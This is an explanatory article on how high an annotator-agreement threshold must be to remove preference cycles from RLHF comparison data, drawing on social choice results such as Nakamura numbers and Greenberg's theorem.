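# How much agreement among annotators rules out cycles in aggregated preferences

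## What is a preference cycle, and how could an agreement threshold remove it?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. People compare answers to the same question, and the company adjusts its model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. A preference cycle arises when most people prefer answer A to answer B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Combining people's rankings can produce a cycle even when each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in eighteenth-century France while studying elections. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have worked on it ever since.

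An obvious remedy is to keep only the preferences that a large share of annotators agree on and discard the close ones. Removing any one preference from a cycle breaks it. The threshold is hard to choose because it must be high enough to break the cycles without discarding most of the data.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces several responses to a prompt, and annotators, the counterparts of voters in social choice theory, say which they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an influential early set-up in which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and nine yields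 36. Other projects show only two responses and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one of them. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often keep only which response the annotator preferred, and drop the strength of the preference before training.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs a single number, the response's score. The developers then tune the language model towards responses with high scores. To connect scores with comparisons they normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

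P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Only the difference matters. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training fits the scores to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's lead increases, and grows when the scores put the pair in the wrong order.

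This procedure makes the strong assumption that all annotators share one scale of quality and disagree only because of noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators hold different views, fitting a reward model also aggregates their preferences and implicitly settles the conflicts between them.

### Nineteen annotators in a circle

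Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine, and a model produces three responses. Response A is the most cautious and the longest. B is the shortest and rather cold. C is friendly and fairly short, but careless about the risks. Of 19 annotators, eight care most about brevity and rank the responses B, C, A. Six care most about warmth and rank them C, A, B. Five put caution first and rank them A, B, C. (The medicine is an invented setting; Kok, Shentrup and Smith, in *Condorcet cycles*, give the same numbers for an election.)

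| Pair | In favour | Against | Share in favour | Verdict at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 11 | 8 | 58% | none |
| B over C | 13 | 6 | 68% | B over C |
| C over A | 14 | 5 | 74% | C over A |

Every annotator in this example has consistent preferences, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever response the developer picks as best, a majority prefers another. Researchers have long argued over whether individual people have circular preferences, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, but this example does not depend on the answer.

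No set of scores can reproduce these three verdicts, because scoring A above B and B above C puts A above C, while the annotators favour C over A by 14 to 5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the 11-to-8 split into a lead of 0.32 points for A over B, and the 13-to-6 split into a lead of 0.77 for B over C. These leads add up to 1.09, so the formula predicts that 75% of annotators will prefer A to C, but only 26% do. More annotators with the same mix of views would not reduce the error, because it comes from the form of the model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, showing that where no cycle exists, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

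### Which data can contain a cycle

A cycle can show up only where annotators have compared at least three responses to the same prompt in pairs that form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Data with one pair of responses per prompt cannot show a cycle, however much the annotators disagree, even though the underlying opinions may well be cyclic.

A majority cycle also requires at least three annotators. One person's ranking contains no cycle by construction. With two consistent annotators, a majority means that both agree, so a cycle would have to appear in each one's own ranking, which is impossible. Many datasets have fewer than three annotators per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one annotator per prompt for two well-known datasets, HH and PRISM, and introduces a new one, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged each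 of 2,582 prompts. Cost is one likely reason many datasets use so few annotators, since even a smaller contract with a data vendor can run to about $500,000, according to Lambert.

The form of the question can also hide a cycle. Annotators for Community Alignment saw four responses and picked their favourite. If the 19 annotators above had done only that, B would have received eight votes, C six and A five. Those counts rank the responses B, C, A and don't show that a majority of 11 prefer A to B. Counts of first choices can never form a cycle because they give each response a single score.

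### Removing the weakest link

The support for A over B is the share of all annotators who strictly prefer A to B. Annotators who call the two equal count in the total but support neither. The agreement threshold, q, is always at least 50%. If support in one direction exceeds q, the pair stays in the data with that direction and is called a retained pair. Otherwise, it is dropped. Ordinary majority rule is the case where q is 50%.

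With 19 annotators, a 60% threshold requires at least 12 votes. B over C passes with 13 votes and C over A passes with 14, but A over B fails with 11, which removes the cycle. A cycle survives a threshold only if its least supported link does. Any threshold from 58% to 68% has the same effect here. At 70% only C over A passes, and at 75% none of the three does.

The preferences that remain at 60% are acyclic, meaning that no chain of retained pairs leads from a response back to itself. Transitivity requires that if one response is preferred to a second and the second to a third, the first is also preferred to the third. The remaining preferences are not transitive, because B is preferred to C and C to A, but there is no verdict between B and A. Liu and colleagues treat the two properties as one, which is correct in their setting because they assume that every pair has a winner. Under that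 assumption, they also show that any cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. Checking triples can miss a cycle after filtering, because a filter can drop the pairs A–C and B–D but keep A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, which is a cycle of four responses with no cycle of three inside it.

Scores can fit a set of pairwise preferences as long as it contains no cycle. Scores of 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A fit both retained pairs. But any scores that fit those pairs must place B above A, and 11 of the 19 annotators prefer A to B. The reward model therefore ranks A and B even though the filter left that pair out.

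A pair that fails the threshold must be dropped, not recorded as a tie. A tie would give A and B equal scores, which contradicts the other two verdicts, since they place B above C and C above A. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* makes the same distinction for single judgments. When a person rated two video clips as equally good, the researchers recorded an even split. When the person could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the database.

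Developers already filter by agreement, usually to improve data quality rather than to remove cycles. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments on each pair of responses, on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. A pair can pass this filter despite substantial disagreement. If three of five annotators call the first response better and two call the second better, the three agree perfectly and the pair passes, with a support of 60% by the definition above. Each prompt also has only two responses, so there are no cycles for the filter to remove.

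### A supermajority rule without a status quo

Overriding a US president's veto takes two-thirds of Congress, and closing a debate in the Senate takes three-fifths. If the vote falls short, the veto stands or the debate continues. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call these rules asymmetrical because one option is the default and wins without having to reach the special majority itself. This is why supermajority rules have a reputation for conservatism. They contrast these with a symmetrical rule, under which either option needs the same special majority and neither wins if neither reaches it. An agreement threshold on preference data is a symmetrical rule because neither response is the default.

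The difference determines whether the threshold removes the cycle. Suppose a 60% rule treated A as the status quo against B. B's eight votes would fall short of the 12 needed, so A would still beat B, and the cycle would return because the other two pairs meet the threshold. If B were the status quo, the cycle would disappear, but B would beat A with eight of 19 votes solely because it was labelled the status quo. Only leaving the pair undecided breaks the cycle without arbitrarily favouring a response.

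Goodin and List prove that no rule for choosing between two options can treat both options alike, give no verdict only when the votes are exactly even, and let a minority block a decision. Simple majority doesn't let a minority block a decision, the parliamentary kind of supermajority doesn't treat the options alike, and the symmetrical kind can give no verdict even when one side has more votes. In the example, eight annotators are enough to block a verdict in either direction, and exactly eight prefer B to A.

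They also show that, when everyone votes for one of two options, only symmetrical special-majority rules meet four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible set of votes (an open verdict counts as a result), count all voters equally, treat both options equally, and never hurt an option for gaining a vote. These rules range from simple majority to a rule that never decides anything. A developer who judges each pair on its own votes and accepts these conditions therefore has only the height of the threshold left to choose.

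How serious a problem open verdicts are depends partly on what the votes mean. If annotators are fallible judges of a fact, a high threshold works like a standard of proof. Goodin and List show that open verdicts become very rare in a large enough group, provided that each voter is more often right than wrong, voters err independently and the rule requires a fixed lead in votes. If the threshold is a percentage instead, open verdicts can stay common however large the group is. For example, if each annotator is right 55% of the time, support for the right answer settles near 55% as the group grows, so a 60% threshold discards the pair no matter how many people the developer asks. If the votes express different values, there may be no fact for a larger group to converge on.

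A 60% threshold removed the cycle among the 19 annotators because their weakest majority was 58%, but it does not remove every cycle. If three equal groups hold the same three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), two-thirds of the population prefers A to B, two-thirds prefers B to C, and two-thirds prefers C to A. All three majorities pass the 60% threshold, so the cycle remains.

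## How high must the threshold be if nothing is assumed about the annotators' views?

No cycle among three responses can have more than two-thirds support at every step. A threshold of two-thirds therefore removes every such cycle, whatever the annotators think, as long as support must exceed the threshold, not just equal it. The threshold rises to 75% for four responses and 90% for ten. In general, it is (m−1)/m, where m is the number of responses to one prompt.

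### Counting votes around a cycle

The proof starts with a cycle of k responses, in which the group prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and prefers the last to the first. An annotator with consistent preferences can agree with at most k−1 of these k steps, because agreeing with all of them would make the annotator's own preferences a cycle. The support for the k steps therefore adds up to at most k−1, so the average support is at most (k−1)/k. The weakest step cannot have more support than the average, so a threshold of (k−1)/k drops at least that step from every cycle of k responses.

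In the medicine example, the three steps of the cycle had 38 votes between them, or two for each of the 19 annotators, so their average support was exactly two-thirds.

Since (k−1)/k rises with k, the longest possible cycle determines the threshold. With m responses, only cycles of up to m steps matter, because a longer cycle passes through some response twice and so contains a shorter cycle. A threshold of (m−1)/m is therefore high enough to rule out cycles of every length.

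Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, trace the result to three papers from the 1970s, which differ in what they require of each voter. Craven proved it in 1971 for voters who rank all the options without ties. Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, required only that no voter's own preferences contain a cycle. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, allowed ties and found a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of options. Ferejohn and Grether's condition suits annotation well, because the counting argument still applies when an annotator prefers A to B and B to C but sees no difference between A and C.

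The threshold does not depend on the number of prompts. If annotators compare only some of the pairs of responses, the formula can give a higher threshold than necessary, because the necessary threshold depends on the longest loop in the comparisons. If annotators compare each response only with one fixed reference answer, there are no loops, so any threshold rules out cycles. In OpenAI's set-up, where annotators ranked four to nine responses, every pair is compared and the formula gives thresholds from 75% to 89%.

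### Rotated rankings

No lower threshold would rule out every cycle. Suppose four equal groups of annotators rank four responses as A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Each ranking moves the top response of the previous one to the bottom. Every group prefers A to B except the second, which ranks A last. By the same reasoning, three of the four groups prefer B to C, C to D, and D to A. Each step therefore has exactly 75% support, so a threshold of 74% would keep the whole cycle and a threshold of 75% would remove all of it. The same construction works for any number of responses m, since m equal groups with the m rotations give each step support of (m−1)/m.

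| Responses to a prompt | Support must exceed | Votes needed out of 100 | Share of annotators who can block any verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 67 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 76 | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 81 | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 91 | 10% |

Bubboloni and Gori (2018), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, state the theorem in both directions for strict rankings. If beating an option requires more than (m−1)/m of the votes, at least one option is certain to be unbeaten. At any lower requirement, there are rankings that leave every option beaten. If there are no cycles, some option must be unbeaten, because a person who starts at any option and keeps moving to one that beats it must eventually stop. If there is a cycle, every option in it is beaten by another option in it, so that set has no unbeaten option.

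Some researchers report the margin, which is the share in favour minus the share against, instead of support. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on comparing AI systems, includes the three-response version of the rotation example, with three raters and a margin of one-third at every step. When nobody is undecided, a margin of one-third corresponds to support of two-thirds, and the threshold (m−1)/m becomes a margin of (m−2)/m. That margin is 50% for four responses and 80% for ten.

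A developer who uses the three-response threshold on four responses can still end up with a cycle. At 70%, no cycle of three can survive. But the four groups above split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so the filter drops only those two pairs and keeps the cycle of four.

### Small panels

Votes come in whole numbers, so with only a handful of annotators it is easier to state the threshold as a count than as a percentage. If one response beats another when at least r of the n annotators prefer it, then any group of at least r annotators is called a winning coalition. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions such that no annotator belongs to all of them. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2010) restates Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem, which implies that consistent annotators can never produce a cycle if there are fewer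 responses than the Nakamura number. With that many responses or more, some set of views produces a cycle.

A winning coalition supports each step of a cycle. An annotator who belonged to all of these coalitions would agree with every step and so would hold cyclic preferences. A cycle among consistent annotators therefore needs coalitions with no common member. If a coalition needs at least r of the n annotators to win, it leaves out at most n−r of them, so leaving out everybody at least once takes at least n/(n−r) coalitions. Rounded up to a whole number, this is the Nakamura number. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) credits the formula to Ferejohn and Grether and to Peleg.

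They illustrate it with a rule of three votes out of five, for which 5/2 rounds up to 3. Any two groups of three overlap, but the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} have no common member. These coalitions produce a cycle if annotators 1 and 2 rank the responses C, A, B; annotator 3 ranks them A, B, C; and annotators 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by four to one.

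| Votes needed | Share | n/(n−r) | Fewest responses that can form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | infinite | none |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 3.33 | 4 |

In simpler terms, the number of annotators must be greater than the number of responses times the number of annotators whose votes are not needed. If seven of ten annotators must agree, three votes are not needed. Three responses then cannot form a cycle, because three times three is nine, but four responses can, because four times three is twelve. To rule out cycles among four responses, a developer has to require eight votes.

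With three or more responses, a panel of three annotators must be unanimous to rule out cycles, because two votes out of three do not exceed two-thirds. Adding annotators does not always help. Under simple majority rule, four annotators cannot produce a cycle among three responses, because a majority requires three votes, or 75%. With five annotators, a cycle is possible because three votes are still a majority but make up 60%.

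Some developers may want to give more weight to annotators with a better record, and the guarantee still holds if they do. Freixas and Kurz prove that n/(n−r) remains a lower bound for the Nakamura number when n is the total weight and r is the weight needed. The argument is the same as before, with weights in place of head counts. The true number can be higher, so a weighted panel can sometimes avoid cycles with more responses than the formula implies. In one of their examples, with 16 players of three different weights and a quota of 90%, the formula gives 10 and the true number is 11.

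When there are at least as many responses as annotators, such as nine responses and five annotators, even one missing vote can allow a cycle. Only unanimous verdicts are then safe, so every annotator has a veto over every pair. A different rule could spread this veto power differently but could not remove it. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) studies all rules that never produce a cycle, judge each pair only on the preferences about that pair, and follow the group when it is unanimous. Under any such rule, if there are more responses than annotators, some annotator must be able to veto at least a certain share of the pairs, and that share approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

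Larger panels can avoid vetoes, but only if some pairs may be left without a verdict. According to *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011), a rule without a veto can have a Nakamura number above three only if some splits of the votes give neither side a win. A rule that gives a verdict on every split and lets nobody veto can therefore produce cycles with only three responses. Any rule that prevents cycles among three or more responses without giving anyone a veto must allow the open verdicts that Goodin and List describe.

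### Retained pairs that do not add up

The medicine example showed that retained pairs can be free of cycles without being transitive. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that if every pair has a verdict and there are no cycles, the verdicts must be transitive. The result also holds when ties count as verdicts, if a chain such as A over B, B over C, C level with A counts as a cycle.

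The support that two retained pairs guarantee to the third is surprisingly low. Write s(A,B) for the support for A over B. At most a share 1 − s(A,B) of annotators fail to prefer A to B, and at most 1 − s(B,C) fail to prefer B to C. Everyone else prefers A to B and B to C, and so, if their own preferences are transitive, prefers A to C. Hence

s(A,C) ≥ s(A,B) + s(B,C) − 1.

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, only 40% are guaranteed to prefer A to C, so as many as 60% could prefer C to A. Suppose four of ten annotators rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and three rank them B, C, A. Seven prefer A to B and seven prefer B to C, but six prefer C to A. A two-thirds threshold keeps the first two verdicts and drops the third. Any scores that fit the retained pairs must then place A above C, although six of the ten annotators prefer C.

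A stricter aim than removing cycles is to ensure that no order implied by the retained pairs contradicts a majority. If A over B and B over C each have more than 75% support, the inequality guarantees that A over C has more than 50%. A threshold of 75% is therefore enough for three responses, compared with 66.7% for removing cycles alone. Each extra step in a chain can lose another group of annotators, so the threshold rises to 83.3% for four responses and 94.4% for ten.

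Full transitivity, where A over C passes whenever A over B and B over C pass, requires an even higher threshold. In general, only unanimity guarantees it. If all annotators prefer A to B and B to C, then everyone with transitive preferences also prefers A to C. A threshold of four votes out of five is too low. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A and one ranks them C, A, B. Then A over B and B over C get four votes each, but A over C gets only three and fails.

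### Annotators with cyclic preferences

All of this assumes that each annotator is consistent. Ranking the responses from best to worst, as OpenAI's contractors did, guarantees this, but annotators who judge pairs one at a time can contradict themselves. Suppose that responses A, B and C are increasingly accurate and long, and that an annotator picks the shorter response unless the other is much more accurate. The annotator may then prefer A to B and B to C, where the differences in accuracy are small, but C to A, where the difference is large.

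A short derivation, which extends the counting argument and is not itself a published theorem, shows how much this matters. Let c be the share of annotators who agree with every step of a given cycle of k responses. They contribute k votes each, and the others contribute at most k−1. The total support is then at most

ck + (1 − c)(k − 1) = k − 1 + c,

and the weakest step has support of at most (k−1+c)/k. To exclude every cycle among m responses, the threshold therefore has to rise from (m−1)/m to (m−1+c)/m. If 10% of annotators are cyclic, it rises from 66.7% to 70% for three responses, from 75% to 77.5% for four, and from 90% to 91% for ten.

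The increase is modest, and it is a worst case, because it assumes that all the inconsistent annotators have preferences that cycle through the same responses in the same direction. A shared habit, such as how they trade off length against accuracy, could cause this, but carelessness probably would not. An annotator whose preferences cycle in the opposite direction agrees with none of the steps and makes the cycle weaker. If the 10% split evenly between the two directions, the bound for three responses falls to 65%, slightly lower than if everyone were consistent.

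A developer who only wants to find one good response per prompt needs less consistency from annotators. Kumabe and Mihara show that, under the same condition on the Nakamura number, an unbeaten option exists even if individual preferences contain cycles, provided that each person has at least one option to which they prefer no other. This is easy to see for a percentage threshold. Among m responses, at least one must be a favourite of at least 1/m of the annotators. Nobody in that group prefers another response to it, so no other response can be preferred to it by more than (m−1)/m of the annotators. But the other responses can still form a cycle. If every annotator puts A first and has the same cycle among B, C and D, then A is unbeaten and the cycle below it is unanimous. The developer can still pick A, but the cycle is a problem for a reward model that has to score all four responses.

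### Answers of "about the same"

The total in the definition of support includes annotators who find two responses about equally good. Leaving them out and calculating support only among those who expressed a preference can remove the guarantee entirely, as a small constructed example shows.

Suppose three annotators compare three responses, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each finds the other two pairs about the same, so nobody holds a cyclic view. If agreement is measured as a share of all three annotators, each preference has one-third support, and even simple majority rule drops all of them. If annotators who are undecided on a pair are left out, each preference has one vote and 100% agreement. The result is a unanimous cycle, which no threshold can remove without rejecting all the data. A larger panel doesn't necessarily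 help, because a hundred annotators of each kind would give the same result.

Ordinary annotators could give these answers. The first may find A slightly better than C and C slightly better than B, but notice only the larger difference between A and B. Suppose the second ranks the options B, A, C and the third ranks them C, B, A, and each also notices only the difference between their first and last choices. Then two of the three lean towards B over A, although the recorded verdict is unanimously for A. The leanings are reversed in the same way on the other two pairs. Leaving out the undecided annotators on each pair has therefore produced a cycle that runs in the opposite direction to the majority leanings.

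The problem arises because "about the same" is not transitive in this example. The first annotator finds A about the same as C, and C about the same as B, but not A about the same as B. If equality is transitive for each annotator, the original threshold still works when undecided annotators are left out of the count. This too is a derivation, not a result from the literature. Suppose each annotator gives every response a mark from one to five, and two responses are equal only if they have the same mark. A cycle ends at the response where it started, so if an annotator's marks go down at one step, they must go up at another. An annotator who agrees with any step of the cycle therefore disagrees with at least one other, and agrees with at most k−1 steps for each disagreement. Over all annotators and steps, the ratio of agreements to disagreements is then at most k−1 to one. At least one step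 has a ratio no higher than that, so at most (k−1)/k of the annotators with a preference on that step agree with it.

So developers who collect separate ratings can leave out the ties, while those who ask about pairs should keep them in the denominator, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If five annotators out of ten prefer A, one prefers B and four see no difference, support for A is 50% with the ties included and 83% without them, so a 75% threshold drops the pair only if the ties are included. Even without ties, a cycle can pass the threshold if different people judge different pairs, because the proof requires each annotator to have judged every pair in the cycle.

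## Does the threshold fall when judgments rest on only a few dimensions?

The threshold falls if a few numbers describe how annotators differ and determine their preferences in a regular enough way. With d dimensions, a threshold of d/(d+1) then removes every cycle, however many responses there are. That is 50% for one dimension, 66.7% for two and 75% for three. Greenberg's 1979 theorem, the best known with this fraction, assumes less about the annotators and does not rule out cycles.

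### One dimension

Suppose responses to a prompt differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is above or below that ideal. The economist Duncan Black studied such preferences in 1948 and called them single-peaked. Annotators can disagree about the ideal, and two people with the same ideal can disagree about whether slightly too long is worse than slightly too short. But no annotator ranks the middle one of any three lengths last.

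That is enough to prevent cycles under simple majority rule. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, gives a short proof. Let A, B and C be in order of length, and suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one annotator, so someone prefers both C to A and A to B. That person ranks B last, which is impossible because B is in the middle. A cycle in the opposite direction fails in the same way, since someone would have to prefer A to C and C to B.

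In the medicine example, some annotators rank A last, some rank B last and some rank C last. Whichever response an ordering puts in the middle, some annotators rank it last, so no ordering of the three makes all 19 annotators single-peaked.

Higher thresholds also rule out cycles. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) shows that the retained pairs are even transitive under every rule from simple majority upwards. The reason is easiest to see when B lies between A and C. Anyone who prefers A to B has an ideal point on A's side of B, and so also prefers A to C. Support for A over C is therefore at least as high as support for A over B.

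Ties can make majority preferences intransitive even when individual preferences are single-peaked. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, give an example in which half the voters rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them B, C, A. A ties with both B and C, although everyone prefers B to C. Dropping tied pairs avoids the problem. So does using an odd number of annotators, which also ensures that the median annotator's favourite beats every other response.

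Single-peakedness is a strong assumption. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings, of which only 512 are single-peaked for a given order of the responses. In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition called value restriction. It requires every set of three responses to include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle one in the order last. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that French presidential elections also met it, because voters either admired or detested Jean-Marie Le Pen and so never ranked him between the Gaullist and the Socialist.

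Value restriction is satisfied exactly when no three annotators have the three rotated rankings of any three responses. With an odd number of annotators, it makes majority preferences transitive. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, no weaker condition guarantees this when a developer knows only which rankings are possible, not how many people hold each. In a real dataset, though, three annotators out of a thousand can violate it, even when the other 997 agree on everything and there is no cycle.

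Neither condition carries over to two dimensions. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are at the corners of a triangle, with one annotator near each corner, shifted slightly towards the next corner round. If annotators prefer closer responses, their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension.

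### What Greenberg's theorem guarantees

Greenberg's theorem covers any number of dimensions. It assumes that the alternatives fill a compact convex set of dimension d, meaning a bounded region that includes its edge and everything between any two of its points. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes to an alternative do not reverse a clear preference. They must also be convex, so that an annotator who likes two alternatives at least as much as a third also likes any blend of the two at least as much as the third.

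Suppose one alternative beats another when at least r of the n annotators prefer it. Greenberg proved that an unbeaten alternative exists for every possible set of such preferences if and only if

r > (d/(d+1)) × n.

When support has to exceed the threshold, as here, a threshold of exactly d/(d+1) is therefore high enough.

Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain why r cannot be lower. In two dimensions, suppose the ideal points of three annotators are the corners of a triangle, and each annotator prefers alternatives closer to their own ideal point. Everyone prefers the nearest point of the triangle to any alternative outside it. Moving an alternative in the triangle straight towards a side it is not already on brings it closer to the two annotators at the ends of that side. Every alternative therefore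 loses to some other one by at least two votes to one. The same construction works in d dimensions with d+1 annotators.

Dividing a cake among n people has the same structure. The shares add up to one, so there are n−1 dimensions. Whatever the division, some n−1 people would prefer to take the remaining person's slice and split it among themselves. Crès and Tvede (2025) use this example to introduce Greenberg's theorem in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*. They regard the theorem as limited because the majority it requires approaches unanimity when there are many dimensions.

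A more basic limitation for preference data is that the theorem guarantees only that one alternative is unbeaten. The rest can still form a cycle below it, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose every annotator ranks a balanced response first, and three equal groups rank three specialised responses below it as ABC, BCA and CAB. The specialised responses then form a cycle with two-thirds support at every step. The survey gives this example for preferences that are single-peaked on a branching tree instead of a line, and reports Gabrielle Demange's 1982 proof that any branching permits such cycles.

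The unbeaten alternative may also be one that nobody has written. Under Greenberg's theorem, it can lie anywhere in the region, but an annotator sees only a handful of responses, and there may be none near it. If annotators judge by distance, it is a point where any straight cut through it leaves at least a share 1/(d+1) of the annotators on each side, counting those on the cut.

### Ten responses on a circle

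The theorem gives a finite list of responses little protection against cycles. For example, ten responses might differ in two dimensions, such as formality and level of detail, and lie on a circle. The disc inside the circle contains all the blends of these responses. Under Greenberg's assumptions, an annotator can rank the ten in any order.

In any ranking of the ten responses, the top two form a line segment, the top three a triangle, the top four a four-sided figure, and so on. Each shape contains the one before it but no lower-ranked response, because a point on a circle never lies between other points of the same circle. The shapes can therefore serve as the contour lines of a hill with the favourite response at its summit. If they are enlarged slightly so that the hill has no cliffs, an annotator who prefers higher ground has continuous and convex preferences and ranks the responses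 in the chosen order.

Ten equal groups of annotators can thus hold the ten rotated rankings, which gives every step of the cycle 90% support. This exceeds Greenberg's threshold of 66.7% for two dimensions. Some alternative in the disc is still unbeaten, but it isn't one of the ten responses, because each of those loses to another that 90% of annotators prefer.

A hundred responses on the circle would allow cycles with 99% support. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, lower the threshold to 64% by restricting both individual preferences and the spread of opinion.

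The assumptions do not help because they restrict each annotator separately. Convexity rules out some preferences over the whole disc, but it does not connect one annotator's preferences with another's. A lower threshold for all pairs requires such a connection.

### Half-space preferences

Suppose we represent each annotator as a point in d-dimensional space. Preferences are half-space preferences if, for every pair of responses, a flat boundary separates the annotators who prefer one response from those who prefer the other. The boundary is a point when d = 1, a line when d = 2, and a plane when d = 3. The region on either side of it is a half-space.

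Two common models of judgment have this property. In one, annotators score each response on d features and add up the scores with personal weights. If w₁ to w_d are an annotator's weights and f₁ to f_d are the features, the annotator prefers A to B when

w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + w_d(f_d(A) − f_d(B)) > 0.

For a given pair of responses, the feature differences are fixed, so the weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space. The features can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as all annotators use the same ones and differ only in their weights.

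In the other model, each annotator has an ideal point and prefers the response closer to it. The points equally far from both responses form the boundary, which is also flat. More generally, it is enough that anyone whose views lie between those of two people who prefer A to B also prefers A to B.

In one dimension, the annotators can be lined up so that, for any two responses A and B, those who prefer A are all to the left or all to the right of those who prefer B. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, discuss this as order restriction, a classic condition under which majority voting produces no cycles. Unlike single-peakedness, it orders the annotators rather than the responses. It also allows fewer different rankings at once, at most 46 for ten responses.

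### Helly's theorem

The guarantee for more dimensions follows from a theorem in geometry that Eduard Helly discovered in 1913. If every d+1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. In a plane, for example, it is enough to check every group of three. The argument about cycles uses the equivalent statement that if the whole collection has no common point, then some d+1 or fewer of the sets have none.

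In any cycle among annotators with half-space preferences, the supporters of each step lie in a half-space. These half-spaces cannot all share a point, because an annotator at that point, real or hypothetical, would agree with every step and so hold cyclic preferences, which is impossible when preferences come from weighted features or distances.

By Helly's theorem, every cycle contains a set of at most d+1 steps whose half-spaces have no common point. If the set has exactly d+1 steps, each annotator agrees with at most d of them. The shares of annotators supporting each step therefore add up to at most d, so the least-supported step has a share of at most d/(d+1). If the set has fewer steps, the bound is lower. Keeping only steps with support above d/(d+1) therefore removes at least one step from every cycle, whatever its length.

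Annotators with unrestricted views might each disagree with only one step of a ten-step cycle. When judgments rest on only two dimensions, some three of the ten steps are incompatible, so each annotator has to disagree with at least one of those three. *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura's to Greenberg's theorems* (Saari, 2014) gives a common explanation for the Nakamura number, Greenberg's theorem and single-peakedness.

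If annotators judge the ten responses on a circle by distance, they can hold at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. This is because each of the 45 pairs of responses is separated by a straight line through the circle's centre, and these lines divide the plane into at most 90 sectors, each with one ranking. The ten rotated rankings cannot all be among them, because together they would give the cycle 90% support, and the limit in two dimensions is 66.7%.

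The threshold of (m−1)/m for m responses still applies to annotators with half-space preferences. The lower of the two thresholds is enough, so the necessary threshold is

s/(s+1), where s is the smaller of d and m−1.

This threshold cannot be any lower. In d dimensions, d+1 responses can all be the same distance from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane or a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. According to the survey, annotators who judge by distance can then hold any ranking of these responses, including all the rotated ones. The survey also reports a result by Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier, consistent with the Helly bound, that distances in m−2 dimensions can never produce all m rotated rankings of m responses.

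### Counting the dimensions

| Dimensions | Support must exceed | Votes needed out of 5 | Votes needed out of 100 | Fewest responses for which the threshold is lower than (m−1)/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 51 | 3 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 4 | 67 | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 76 | 5 |
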